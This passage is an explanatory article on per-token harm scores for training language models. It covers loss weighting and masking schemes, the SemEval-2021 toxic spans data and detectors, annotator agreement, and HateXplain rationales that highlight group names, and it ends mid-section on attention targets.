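# Per-token harm scores for training language models: span detectors, attribution and their errors

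## What a per-token harm score is and how training uses it

A per-token harm score is a number that records how harmful, or how relevant to a harmful topic, a person or program judges a token (a small piece of text) to be. Developers use these scores to make a language model learn less from the harmful words in a text than from the harmless words around them. The scores come from people who highlight the offensive parts of a comment, from classifiers trained on those highlights, from general-purpose language models asked to do the highlighting, and from several less direct methods. All of these sources make mistakes, which affect what the model learns.

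A token is the unit of text that a language model processes. Common words usually make one token each, while rarer words break into several pieces. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, given everything before it. Training raises the probability of the token that in fact came next. The ordinary loss over a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, as Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, write it for a whole corpus, is

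$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the preceding text. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to bring the total down.

A language model trained with the ordinary loss on the comment "You stupid idiot, the Danube flows into the Black Sea" learns to produce both the insult and the fact. Suppose a document classifier, which gives one harm score to a whole text, scores this comment at 0.9. A developer who discards everything above 0.5 loses the fact along with the insult, while one who sets the cutoff at 0.95 keeps both. No cutoff can separate them, because the score applies to the whole comment. Longer texts can lose more harmless material this way, since a single insult in a 2,000-word article forces the same choice about the whole article.

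### Putting the score into the loss

The general form gives each token its own loss weight $w_t$. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, write it as

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad w_t \ge 0.$$

A weight of 1 trains on the token as usual, and a weight of 0 removes it as a prediction target. Values in between make the token count for less, and values above 1 make it count for more. The optimizer updates the model but treats these weights as constants.

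Document filtering is the special case in which all tokens of a text share one weight, 0 or 1. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) defines its filter this way, averaging the scores of a document's sentences and setting the document's loss to zero if the average falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Token weights also have many uses unrelated to harm. *Rho-1* (2024) keeps the tokens that a reference model marks as useful, to make training more efficient, and *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) weights tokens by corpus statistics meant to measure how informative they are.

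For harm, the simplest scheme is a hard mask. The developer picks a threshold $\tau$ and sets $w_t = 0$ wherever the score reaches it and $w_t = 1$ elsewhere. If the mask covers "You stupid idiot", the model isn't trained to produce those three words, but they remain in the context when it predicts "the" and "Danube". *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called SLUNG, one variant of which is a hard mask. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) also tries a stricter version that replaces the flagged tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them, but this leaves gaps in the context.

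Some schemes scale up the remaining weights so that the total stays the same. If three of ten words are masked, each of the other seven then has a weight of 10/7, or about 1.43.

Continuous weights preserve the difference between a score of 0.55 and one of 0.99, which a mask discards. The most obvious choice is $w_t = 1 - s_t$, for a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1. Korbak and colleagues use an exponential, $w = \exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is a reward (for toxicity, minus the probability that a sentence is toxic) and $\beta$ sets how steeply the weight falls. With $\beta = 0.5$, a sentence of toxicity 0.9 gets a weight of about 0.17, which applies to every token in it, including "Danube". A second version replaces $R$ with $R - V_t$, where $V_t$ is the model's estimate, at token $t$, of the reward the sentence will receive. The weights then vary within the sentence, but they reflect changes in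 the estimate for the whole sentence rather than a judgment of each word. In all of these schemes, a small positive weight makes the model learn a token more slowly but doesn't train it to avoid that token.

Reversal takes a different loss. The unlikelihood loss on a token with probability $p$ is $-\log(1 - p)$, which shrinks as $p$ shrinks. Welleck and colleagues introduced it to stop models from repeating themselves, and there the penalized tokens were words from earlier in the text, set against the true next word. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) includes a version in which the penalized token is the current one itself, with a penalty scaled token by token. Applied to flagged tokens, this gives

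$$L = -\sum_{t\ \text{unflagged}} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{t\ \text{flagged}} \log\bigl(1 - p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength of the penalty. The penalty is tiny (0.01) for a token that the model already considers improbable at $p = 0.01$, and large (2.3) at $p = 0.9$. This makes a wrong flag more serious than it is under a mask. A harmless word wrongly masked simply goes unlearned at that spot, whereas unlikelihood trains the model away from it. Korbak and colleagues apply the penalty to every token of a low-scoring sentence, so their version would push down "Danube" together with "idiot".

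In reinforcement learning the model generates the text itself and a reward function grades the result. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the usual picture: each token is an action, the prompt and the tokens so far are the state, and the reward is zero until the final token. In its basic form, the update follows the direction

$$\sum_t A_t \, \nabla \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

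where the advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the expected reward is with this token than it is on average at that point. This has the shape of the weighted loss with $A_t$ in the place of $w_t$, except that $A_t$ can be negative.

A reward on one token also affects the tokens before it, because each token's advantage depends on all the reward still to come. Suppose the model generates the Danube comment and receives $-1$ on the last word. The penalty then counts against every word, including those about geography. If the $-1$ is on "idiot" instead, it counts against the words up to and including "idiot" but not those from "the" onward. GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, gives all tokens of an answer the same credit, according to *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026). *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model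 Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) instead places rewards along the text, at the end of each sentence or part of a sentence.

### Four questions behind a score

All of these formulas take the score as given. But people who produce "toxicity" or "harm" scores have asked at least four different things:

- Is this word offensive in itself?
- Did it cause the document's label?
- Is the text unsafe by this point?
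- Would training on this token teach something unwanted?

The existing sources of scores answer different ones, and the answers diverge even on ten words about the Danube.

A word list scores whether a word is offensive in itself, so "idiot" gets the same score in the comment above as in a sentence about Dostoevsky's novel. Several entrants used such lists in a 2021 contest on finding toxic spans, where a span is a contiguous stretch of text. The organizers instead gave human raters comments that a majority of earlier raters had already judged toxic, and asked them to highlight the parts responsible (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021, *SemEval-2021 Task 5*).

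That is a question about causes, and it sometimes has no good answer. Pavlopoulos and colleagues point out that a comment can be toxic without containing any toxic span. A harmless comment can also contain words that count as toxic elsewhere. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021), in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, add that whole expressions can be toxic when none of their words is. For example, a word list would not flag "Go back where you came from."

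Whether the text is unsafe so far depends on every token up to and including the current one. On the strictest reading, the first unsafe token and every token after it count as unsafe, which is called an onset label. In the comment, this covers everything from "stupid" to the end, including "Danube" and "Sea". An onset label is useful for deciding whether to cut off a chatbot mid-answer, but as a loss mask it would remove the fact that the developer hoped to keep. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem in their toxicity reward by using the change in a classifier's score. They take the score of the text before a sentence and subtract the score of the text including it. A sentence that adds toxicity receives a penalty, and a clean sentence after it receives roughly zero.

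A loss weight should depend on whether training on the token would teach the model something unwanted. This is the hardest question to answer because the answer depends on the learner as well as the text. Offensiveness may be irrelevant. Rathi and Radford want a model that lacks medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the tokens they flag are polite. A developer who wanted a model ignorant of European rivers would flag the second half of the Danube comment but not the insult. Even a topic label is only a proxy for what a token would teach. Rathi and Radford cite data attribution work which suggests that tokens within one document differ considerably in their influence on what a model later generates, and nobody can determine that influence by reading the text. Measuring it directly would mean training with and without the token.

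### From marked characters to tokens

People mark harmful spans by character, but models train on tokens, so the character labels have to be converted into token labels. The marked span "You stupid idiot" occupies characters 0 to 15 of the comment, counting from zero. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can report where each token starts and ends, and a script compares those positions with the span's. The script labels tokens wholly inside the span, leaves tokens wholly outside it unlabeled, and needs a rule for tokens that straddle the boundary.

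spaCy's *Doc*, the text object of a common language-processing library, offers three settings for this. "Strict" returns nothing unless the span's edges coincide with token edges. "Contract" keeps only the tokens that lie completely within the span, and "expand" takes every token that the span touches.

The choice matters because many tokenizers for generative models attach the space before a word to the word's own token. A rater who marks just "idiot" marks characters 11 to 15, while the token runs from 10 to 15. Strict alignment and contraction would both return no tokens, and the insult would stay in the training targets. Expansion would flag the token, but it can also extend a rater's mistake. If a rater accidentally drags from "You" to character 18, the "t" of "the", expansion flags the whole word "the" as well.

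Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs found such errors in the contest data, including spans with a stray space at the edge, single marked letters, and a "You" in which only "ou" was marked. They trimmed the spaces, dropped the single letters and extended the remaining spans to whole words, because they considered toxicity a property of words and expressions, not characters. They then split the text into subword tokens and labeled each one. *Lone Pine at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) applies a similar rule to the detector's output, counting a whole word as toxic if the detector flags any piece of it.

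When a span has a graded score, training also needs a rule for assigning that score to the span's tokens. The default is to copy the same value to each token. *Text2Grad* (2025), a reinforcement learning method, also tries two alternatives. One gives nouns and verbs the full value of 1.0 and other words 0.2. The other declines linearly from 1.0 on the first token to 0.1 on the last, so a span of three tokens gets 1.0, 0.55 and 0.1. The rationale for the decline is that early mistakes do the most damage when each token depends on the ones before it.

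### Precision, recall and agreement

To grade a detector, evaluators compare the set $S$ of units it flags with a reference set $G$, usually one that people have marked. Precision is the share of flagged units that are truly harmful, recall is the share of harmful units that the detector flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

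Suppose the reference for the Danube comment is "You stupid idiot" and a detector flags "idiot" and "Black". One of its two flags is right, so precision is 1/2. It found one of three harmful words, so recall is 1/3, and F1 is 0.4. *MIPT-NSU-UTMN at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) gives the contest's official definition, which counts characters instead of words, so recall becomes 5/16 and F1 becomes 0.38. The contest averages F1 over posts, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues needed a special rule for posts with an empty reference, which gives the detector 1 if it flags nothing and 0 if it flags anything.

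Accuracy would be a poor substitute for F1 because it can reward a detector that never flags anything. Such a detector would be right about seven words in ten in the example above, the same as the detector described there. Its accuracy rises as the base rate, the share of tokens in a corpus that are truly harmful, falls. F1 avoids this problem but treats precision and recall symmetrically. A developer may care more about one than the other, since low precision removes harmless words from training and low recall leaves harmful ones in. Raising the threshold usually makes the detector flag fewer harmless words but miss more harmful ones.

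The reference itself comes from people, who disagree. Suppose one rater marks "You stupid idiot" and another marks only "idiot". They agree on eight words of ten, but much of that agreement would arise by chance, since both leave most words unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if each rater kept their own rate of marking but placed the marks at random. Here $p_e = 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.66$, so $\kappa = 0.14/0.34$, or about 0.41. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

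Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$. The observed disagreement $D_o$ is 0.2. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the probability that two judgments drawn at random from all 20 (4 "toxic", 16 "not toxic") differ, which is $2 \times 4 \times 16/(20 \times 19)$, or about 0.34. Alpha is then also about 0.41. The two statistics tend to be close when there are two raters and no missing judgments. But alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing judgments, so it suits crowdsourced marking, where different people see different comments.

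## The SemEval 2021 toxic spans dataset and the detectors trained on it

The most direct way to get per-token harm scores is to have people highlight the toxic words in some comments, train a model on the highlights, and run it on other text. SemEval, a workshop that runs yearly competitions in language processing, held a contest of this kind in 2021 as its Task 5, and 91 teams submitted results. Pavlopoulos and colleagues organized the task and supplied 10,629 English comments with the toxic spans marked. The submitted models are old now, but researchers have kept using the task's data and metric.

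### How raters marked the comments

The comments come from Civil Comments, a start-up that launched in 2015 and had commenters on news sites review one another's posts. It shut down in 2017, and its founders worked with researchers at Google Jigsaw to release more than two million comments. Crowd workers labeled each comment as a whole, and a majority of at least three raters judged about 30,000 of them toxic. The organizers drew the contest comments from that group, so the dataset has none that the earlier raters considered harmless.

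A new set of raters then highlighted the parts of each post that made it toxic. Raters who thought that a post wasn't toxic, or that all of it should be marked, were told to tick a box and highlight nothing. The raters also sorted each span into one of five categories, such as insult or threat, but this was mainly a warm-up exercise, and the organizers later merged the categories. The organizers planned to have seven raters per post, but some posts had as few as two in the training data and three in the test data.

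The organizers labeled a character toxic if a majority of raters had highlighted it. This can leave a toxic post with no toxic span. Take the invented comment "Only a child would believe that. Go back to school." One rater highlights "child", another highlights "Go back to school", and a third ticks the box for the whole comment. All three consider the comment toxic, but no character has more than one vote, so the gold set (the reference used to grade detectors) is empty. If the third rater had highlighted "back to school" instead, those 14 characters would have had two votes each and formed the gold span.

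The tick box causes a worse problem for anyone who uses the labels as loss weights. If every rater judged an entire comment toxic and followed the instructions, its gold set would be empty, like a harmless comment's. A loss mask built from these labels would leave the whole comment in the training targets.

The organizers split the data into three parts, which differ from each other more than you would expect if the split were random. The share of posts with no span comes from *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023), and the other figures come from the organizers.

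| | Trial | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 690 | 7,939 | 2,000 |
| Average post length, in characters | 199 | 205 | 186 |
| Average toxic span length, in characters | 10.8 | 13.1 | 7.9 |
| Average number of toxic spans | 1.43 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Posts with no toxic span | 6.2% | 6.1% | 19.7% |

Raters labeled more than 6,000 of the 7,939 training posts as insulting. Most toxic spans in the training data are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" each occur hundreds of times. Longer expressions such as "white trash" are rarer and vary from one part of the data to another.

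To measure agreement, the organizers calculated Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters on a post, treating each character as marked or unmarked, and averaged the results. Average kappa was 0.61 on 35 posts and always above 0.55 on larger samples of up to 1,000 posts. The organizers considered this reasonably high for such a subjective task. Agreement was well above chance, but a different group of raters would probably have produced noticeably different labels.

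Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether a comment is toxic at all. In a follow-up paper, *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions*, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) gave 87 posts from the same source to five raters each. At least half of each post's original raters had found it toxic. All five new raters found only 31 of the posts toxic, and a majority found 51 toxic. Kappa for the spans was 0.65 on the 31 posts, 0.55 on the 51, and 0.48 on all 87. So people who agree that a comment is toxic also agree fairly well about which parts are toxic.

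### What character F1 rewards

The contest calculates F1 over characters, so the length of a span matters. Suppose the gold span is "piece of crap", which has 13 characters including the spaces, and the detector flags only "crap". All four flagged characters are right, so precision is 1. Recall is 4/13, or 0.31, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.31}{1 + 0.31} \approx 0.47.$$

If the gold span is "piece of crap" and the detector flags only "crap", F1 is 0.47, even though the detector found the offensive word. If it also flags "piece" but skips "of" and the spaces, it has 9 of the 13 characters and F1 rises to 0.82. F1 is also 0.47 when the gold span is "crap" and the detector flags the whole phrase, although flagging too little and flagging too much would have different effects in a loss mask.

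A post with an empty gold set scores 1 if the detector flags nothing and 0 if it flags anything, so wrongly flagging one letter lowers the score as much as wrongly flagging a whole paragraph. This rule has a large effect because 19.7% of the test posts have empty gold sets. A program that never flags anything would score 19.7 (the contest reports F1 as a percentage), which beats the organizers' random baseline of 12.22. A detector that flags something in every post can't score above 80.3.

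### The winning system and the word list

*HITSZ-HLT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the winning entry, which scored 70.83. It combines three models, all built on BERT, a pretrained language model that turns each token into a vector reflecting the words on both sides of it.

Two of the models are sequence labelers. They give each token one of three tags: B for the beginning of a toxic span, I for the inside, and O for anything outside. The correct tags for "a total piece of crap", if the raters marked the last three words, are O O B I I. A model that chose each tag separately would often go wrong on "of", which is harmless nearly everywhere else, and it could also produce impossible sequences, such as an I directly after an O. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a conditional random field (CRF), which scores the whole sequence of tags at once. For a text $x$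 of $n$ tokens with tags $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the score is

$$S(x, y) = h_1(y_1; x) + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \left( h_{k+1}(y_{k+1}; x) + A_{y_k,\, y_{k+1}} \right).$$

Here $h_k$ measures how well a tag fits the token at position $k$, and $A$ is a table of nine learned numbers, one for each pair of neighboring tags. A very low value for the pair O–I rules out the impossible sequence. A high value for I–I can carry a span across a word like "of". The model turns these scores into probabilities by comparing each sequence with all the others:

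$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp S(x, y)}{\sum_{\tilde{y}} \exp S(x, \tilde{y})}.$$

A ten-token comment has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible label sequences, and the model outputs the most probable one. Only one of the two labelers has an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads tokens in order, between BERT and the CRF.

For each token, the third model estimates the probability that a toxic span starts there, then uses that as an extra input to estimate the probability that one ends there. It keeps every start and end with a probability above 0.5 and pairs each start with the nearest end to its right. This works well for a single span, but if there are two, the model may find both starts and miss the first end. The first predicted span then extends to the second end and includes everything in between.

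The results fit this account. The boundary model scored higher than sequence labeling on posts with at most one span (69.11 to 68.49), but sequence labeling scored higher on posts with several spans (77.10 to 73.74). Each of the three models scored about 69.4 overall. The ensemble, which flags a character if at least two models do, scored about 1.4 points higher than the best of them. The runner-up finished 0.06 points behind with a stricter rule, keeping only the characters that both of its components flagged.

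Zhu and colleagues also built a much simpler detector, a word list. They gave each word $w$ in the training data a score,

$$\text{toxicity}(w) = \frac{\text{occurrences of } w \text{ inside toxic spans}}{\text{all occurrences of } w},$$

and put a word on the list if its score was above 0.5. If "stupid" occurred 300 times and raters marked 240 of them, its score would be 0.8 and it would make the list. "Of" would stay off, because even if it turned up in many marked phrases, it occurs far more often elsewhere. The final list had 119 words. The detector flags those words wherever they appear and ignores everything around them. It scored 64.98.

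| Detector | Character F1 on the test set |
|---|---|
| Winning ensemble | 70.83 |
| RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) with a CRF | 69.89 |
| Median entry | 67.58 |
| 119 words learned from the training spans | 64.98 |
| Outside list of 2,989 abusive words | 50.98 |
| Online profanity lists plus toxic words from the training data | 40.86 |
| Outside list of 551 abusive words | 33.07 |
| No flags at all (calculated from the empty posts) | 19.7 |
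| Random characters | 12.22 |

The winning ensemble, three neural networks combined by a vote, thus scored less than six points higher than a list of 119 words looked up without context, and the median entry scored less than three points higher than the list. The ensemble's advantage came from recall (89.66 against 82.22), since the word list had slightly higher average precision (76.71 against 75.01). Most of the gold labels must be words that are insults almost every time they occur. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a detector can handle words whose toxicity depends on context, because such words contribute little to the score.

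The small gap depends on the choice of word list. The two outside lists in the table did far worse, even though one has 25 times as many words. Ranasinghe, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, combined profanity collected from the web with the toxic words from the training data and scored 40.86. The successful list was built from span labels on the same kind of comments and filtered by how often raters had marked each word. Zhu and colleagues tried extending it with synonyms and, separately, with words of similar meaning. Recall rose, but precision fell by more, and both longer lists scored slightly lower. Span labels also gave better results than classifiers of whole posts, which reached 59.87 at best.

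Some teams adjusted their detectors to the metric. Satława, Zamłyńska and colleagues (2021), in *SRPOL DIALOGUE SYSTEMS at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, chose a separate cutoff for each comment. They ranked its characters by predicted toxicity and flagged the top $k$, choosing $k$ to maximize expected F1. This raised the average score from 66.43 to 67.00 when they trained with two kinds of artificial data, but lowered it slightly without that data. Such a cutoff is unlikely to be the best for training a language model, where missed insults and wrongly flagged harmless words may not matter equally.

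### Where the detectors and the labels go wrong

Detectors had the most difficulty with posts in which the gold annotations mark no toxic span. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that many systems seemed to flag something regardless, and that many teams found performance on these posts extremely poor. The training data probably encouraged this, because only 6.1% of training posts have no span, and a detector that always flags something therefore loses little in training. The share is three times as high in the test set, and these posts could account for up to 19.7 of the 29 points that the winner lost.

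The 2022 follow-up gives a more detailed count of errors for a detector based on SpanBERT, a variant of BERT trained to predict whole stretches of text. Out of 1,001 posts, the detector missed some or all of the toxic text in 235, including 217 where it flagged nothing. It flagged text in another 173 posts that had no gold span. It flagged too much in only 10 of the posts that had one. Nearly half the posts in that dataset have no gold span, so if these 1,001 are typical, the detector wrongly flagged text in more than a third of the posts without a gold span and missed toxic text in more than 40% of the others.

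Some of these false alarms are arguably not the detector's mistakes. For example, it flagged part of the post "Or maybe we should place a tax on stupid ideas like yours", as many people would. The post's gold set is empty only because no majority of raters highlighted the same characters.

Phrases are harder to detect than single words. Many systems tended not to flag "of" or "and" inside a longer insult, which lowers F1, as the "piece of crap" example above shows. Short spans are mostly common swear words that a detector can learn one by one, but long spans are rare in the training data and their toxicity depends more on context. The organizers concluded that finding long spans was "far from solved". Detectors also made errors on comments that are toxic without any obviously toxic word, because they had learned to pick out the words with the most negative sentiment.

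The gold labels are inconsistent. Satława and colleagues found that in otherwise similar comments, the raters' combined marks sometimes left out "stupidity", sometimes covered only that word, and sometimes included the words modifying it. Span lengths also varied. In one comment the gold span is all 17 characters of "He is such an ass", while in another, about "an arrogant arse", it covers only the last word. A detector that always flags just the insult would score 0.30 on the first and 1 on the second. Less often, the labels start or stop in the middle of a word, or mark a harmless word and skip a toxic one nearby.

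These errors may matter for training as well as grading. Zhu and colleagues repaired some of them, such as partly marked words, before training their models. Schouten and colleagues later trained a similar BERT detector without this cleaning and scored about five points lower (64.4 against 69.44). They suggest the lack of cleaning and small differences in the training setup as possible reasons.

Satława and colleagues also had 14 people with master's degrees in linguistics re-mark the trial and test sets. Three of them marked each post, following the same instructions as the crowd workers. The linguists marked more text as toxic, including more single words as well as whole sentences, paragraphs and comments. Satława and colleagues judged the new labels more coherent. The comparison shows that people following the same instructions can mark quite different amounts of text. A model trained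 on the linguists' marks would presumably flag more text than one trained on the crowd workers' marks.

According to the organizers, Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs found that racial and ethnic terms receive biased labels, which reflect both the training spans and the text used to pretrain the underlying models. If a detector flags an ethnic group's name because the name often appears near insults, a loss mask would also stop the model from learning to write it in neutral sentences.

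### Harmless comments and other websites

Since every contest post had already been judged toxic, the contest scores don't measure false alarms on ordinary comments. Schouten and colleagues measured these by adding comments from Civil Comments that a majority of raters had marked as not toxic. A BERT detector trained on the contest data flagged text in 49% of them. When a classifier first screened whole comments and the span detector ran only on those classified as toxic, the figure fell to about 5%, while F1 on the toxic comments fell only from 64.4 to 63.9. A contest detector used on mostly harmless text would need a first stage of this kind, or harmless examples in its training data.

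Schouten and colleagues also tested detectors on data from websites they weren't trained on. Their second dataset, HateXplain, consists of posts from Twitter and Gab in which raters highlighted the words that justified a label such as hate speech. On the contest data, BERT scored 64.4 when trained on the same dataset and 25.7 when trained on HateXplain. On HateXplain, it scored 74.9 when trained on the same dataset and 42.7 when trained on the contest data. Word lists learned from the span labels dropped further, from 59.8 to 13.6 on the contest data. General-purpose lists of offensive words need no training on either dataset, and the highest scores among them, 46.1 on the contest data and 47.4 on HateXplain, beat every transferred detector.

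This partly reverses the contest's ranking, in which learned lists beat general ones by a wide margin. Span labels are most useful for text from the same source as the labels. On other text, the neural detectors recalled fewer explicitly toxic words than the word lists did, and they tended to include the target of an insult in the toxic span. The datasets also differ in what they label. In their 2022 follow-up, Pavlopoulos and colleagues flagged every word that HateXplain's raters had highlighted and scored 10.6 on their own data, barely above the 7.3 for random flagging. They attribute the low score to hate speech being only one kind of toxicity.

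### Later datasets

The follow-up released the ToxicSpans dataset, with 11,035 posts, some of which also appeared in the contest. Three raters labeled each post, and a character counted as toxic if at least two of them marked it. About 5,000 posts had no toxic span, a much larger share than in the contest data. The labeling cost $21,089 for 59,486 judgments, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues estimate that labeling spans costs about three times as much as labeling whole posts.

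SpanBERT did best on these data, with an F1 of 63.0. This isn't directly comparable with the contest's 70.83, because the posts and the share of empty ones are different. A lookup that flags any word that occurred inside a toxic span in the training data scored 41.0. It has no frequency filter, so a single marked "piece of crap" makes it flag "of" everywhere. A program that flagged nothing would have scored about 45 because of the rule for empty posts.

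Most newer detectors target other kinds of text. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023) presents one for code review comments. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of such tools for software engineering, gives the detector's precision on toxic words as 0.87, recall as 0.89 and F1 as 0.86. These scores are much higher than the contest scores, but they come from a narrow domain and a token-level metric, and the results on other websites give little reason to expect similar scores elsewhere. *ToxiTrace* (2026) tests span extraction on 2,533 Chinese samples with marked spans. *You Only Prompt Once* (2023) still uses the ToxicSpans data and the per-post F1, and compares T5, a newer language model, with BERT and SpanBERT.

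*Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) is the most thorough re-examination of the labels. Its dataset, TRuST, draws on ToxicSpans, HateXplain and three other sources. It has nearly 300,000 examples, and people labeled 11,498 of them for toxicity, targeted social group and toxic spans. The annotators were six undergraduates of different backgrounds, who went through three rounds of training with detailed instructions. Only three were still available when the span marking began.

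Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 for toxicity, 0.66 for the target group and 0.55 for spans. For the span alpha, Atil and colleagues used MASI to measure the distance between two sets of marked words. MASI starts from the overlap of the sets, which is the number of words in both divided by the number in either. If one annotator marks "You stupid idiot" and another only "idiot", the overlap is 1/3. MASI then adjusts this to treat two sets as closer when one contains the other than when they only partly overlap. Sets with no words in common are furthest apart.

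The result is about the same as the kappa of 0.55 that the contest's organizers reported for crowd workers. The match is partly a coincidence, because one number compares sets of words and the other compares single characters. But if the crowd workers had disagreed mainly because they were careless or poorly instructed, trained annotators should have agreed clearly more. It seems more likely that people differ over which words make a comment toxic.

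The spans in TRuST are again short, with a median of one word and a mean of 1.91, and a few words account for much of the total. Only 1,334 of the 7,065 spans are distinct, and "stupid" and "idiot" are among the five most common words. But in 33% of the examples with span labels, the annotators marked the entire sentence. They may have done this partly because TRuST includes many machine-written examples from a dataset designed around implicit hate, which often has no single offensive word to mark. The longest span in the length statistics has 11 words, so the median and mean presumably leave out many of the whole-sentence cases.

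SemEval's raters had to leave a comment unmarked if it was toxic as a whole, while TRuST's annotators could mark all of it. Every token in such a comment would therefore be masked under TRuST's labels and none under SemEval's, even if both groups judged the comment the same way.

A SpanBERT model trained on the human labels reached a precision of 0.72, a recall of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.70, ahead of all the prompted language models Atil and colleagues tried. It did much better on sentences that were toxic throughout than on those where it had to find particular words. This is a drawback for token weighting, which is meant to separate harmful words from harmless ones in the same sentence. Atil and colleagues then used this model to label spans in the 287,000 examples their annotators hadn't covered, so a detector produced most of the span labels in TRuST.

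## HateXplain and human rationales for hate speech labels

SemEval's raters highlighted the parts of a comment that made it toxic. HateXplain's annotators first labeled each post, then highlighted the words that justified the label, which researchers call a rationale. The tasks differ because a rationale can include words that are harmless in themselves. A post counts as hate speech partly because of whom it attacks, so the group's name may be part of the justification. A developer who used rationales as loss weights could therefore end up suppressing words like "refugees".

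### The posts and the highlights

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains 20,148 English posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from the social network Gab. The researchers found the posts by searching for words on lists from earlier hate speech research, so the dataset isn't a sample of ordinary text. After a pilot task, they selected 253 of 621 crowd workers to annotate the posts.

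Three annotators classified each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and named the groups it targeted. The majority label was hate speech for 5,935 posts, offensive for 5,480 and normal for 7,814. For the other 919 posts, each annotator chose a different label, and Mathew and colleagues left these posts out of their analysis.

Two or three annotators then highlighted words or phrases in each post with a majority label of hate speech or offensive. They weren't always the people who had labeled the post, so some may have been justifying a label they wouldn't have chosen. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, while the average post has 23.4. Posts labeled normal have no highlights.

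Krippendorff's alpha for the three-way label was 0.46, so annotators often disagreed about the class itself. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the rationales on the same dataset.

Mathew and colleagues also measured the overlap between pairs of annotators (the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked). The average was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for simulated annotators who each marked five random words. The 0.36 looks too high, because two random sets of five words from a 23-word post have an average overlap of about 0.13, although shorter posts would raise this. Muscato and colleagues report an overlap of 0.35 between the real annotators, so the 0.54 may be too high as well.

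### Group names in the rationales

The published word counts confirm that annotators highlighted group names. The three most common content words in the hate speech rationales are two slurs and "moslems", and in the offensive rationales they are "retarded", "bitch" and "white". The first set occurs in 30% of the hateful posts and the second in 47% of the offensive ones. Mathew and colleagues don't break these percentages down by word, so the percentages don't show how often annotators marked a neutral group name.

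Individual posts show the problem more clearly. Muscato and colleagues list each annotator's highlights for a post that calls supporters of illegal immigration and "islamic culture refugees" idiots, progressives and globalists:

| Words | Annotators who highlighted them |
|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | 3 of 3 |
| illegal, liberal | 2 of 3 |
| culture, refugees, idiot | 1 of 3 |

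A loss mask based on a majority vote would remove "islamic" and "immigration" from the training targets and leave "idiot" in, which is nearly the opposite of what a developer would want. The one annotator who highlighted "idiot" had labeled the post offensive. The other two had labeled it hate speech, and the people it targeted presumably mattered more for that label than the insult did.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir et al., 2025) includes a similar example, a post that compares letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop and calls anyone who does so an "asshole". The human rationale consists of "allowing", "refugees", "rabid", "foxes" and "nation", and leaves out "asshole", the only swear word in the post.

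How much this matters depends on how a developer uses the marks. If the mask covers "refugees" only in hateful posts, the model can still learn the word from neutral text. The mask may even help, because the model is trained less to name refugees in hateful sentences. Unlikelihood loss would be riskier, because it lowers the probability of "refugees" wherever the word is flagged.

The bigger danger is that a detector learns from the rationales to flag group names, and then flags them in news reports or encyclopedia articles. Also training it on the posts that HateXplain labels normal, with no words marked, could reduce this problem because some of those posts mention the same groups.

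### Turning several highlights into one target

Mathew and colleagues used the rationales to train classifiers of whole posts, so that the classifiers would attend to the same words as people. A model such as BERT uses attention to combine information from different tokens. BERT places a special token at the start of the text and bases its classification on that token's vector. Each attention head, one of several parallel units in a layer, gives every token a weight that determines how much it contributes to this vector. These weights sum to 1, so the target weights built from human highlights must also sum to 1.

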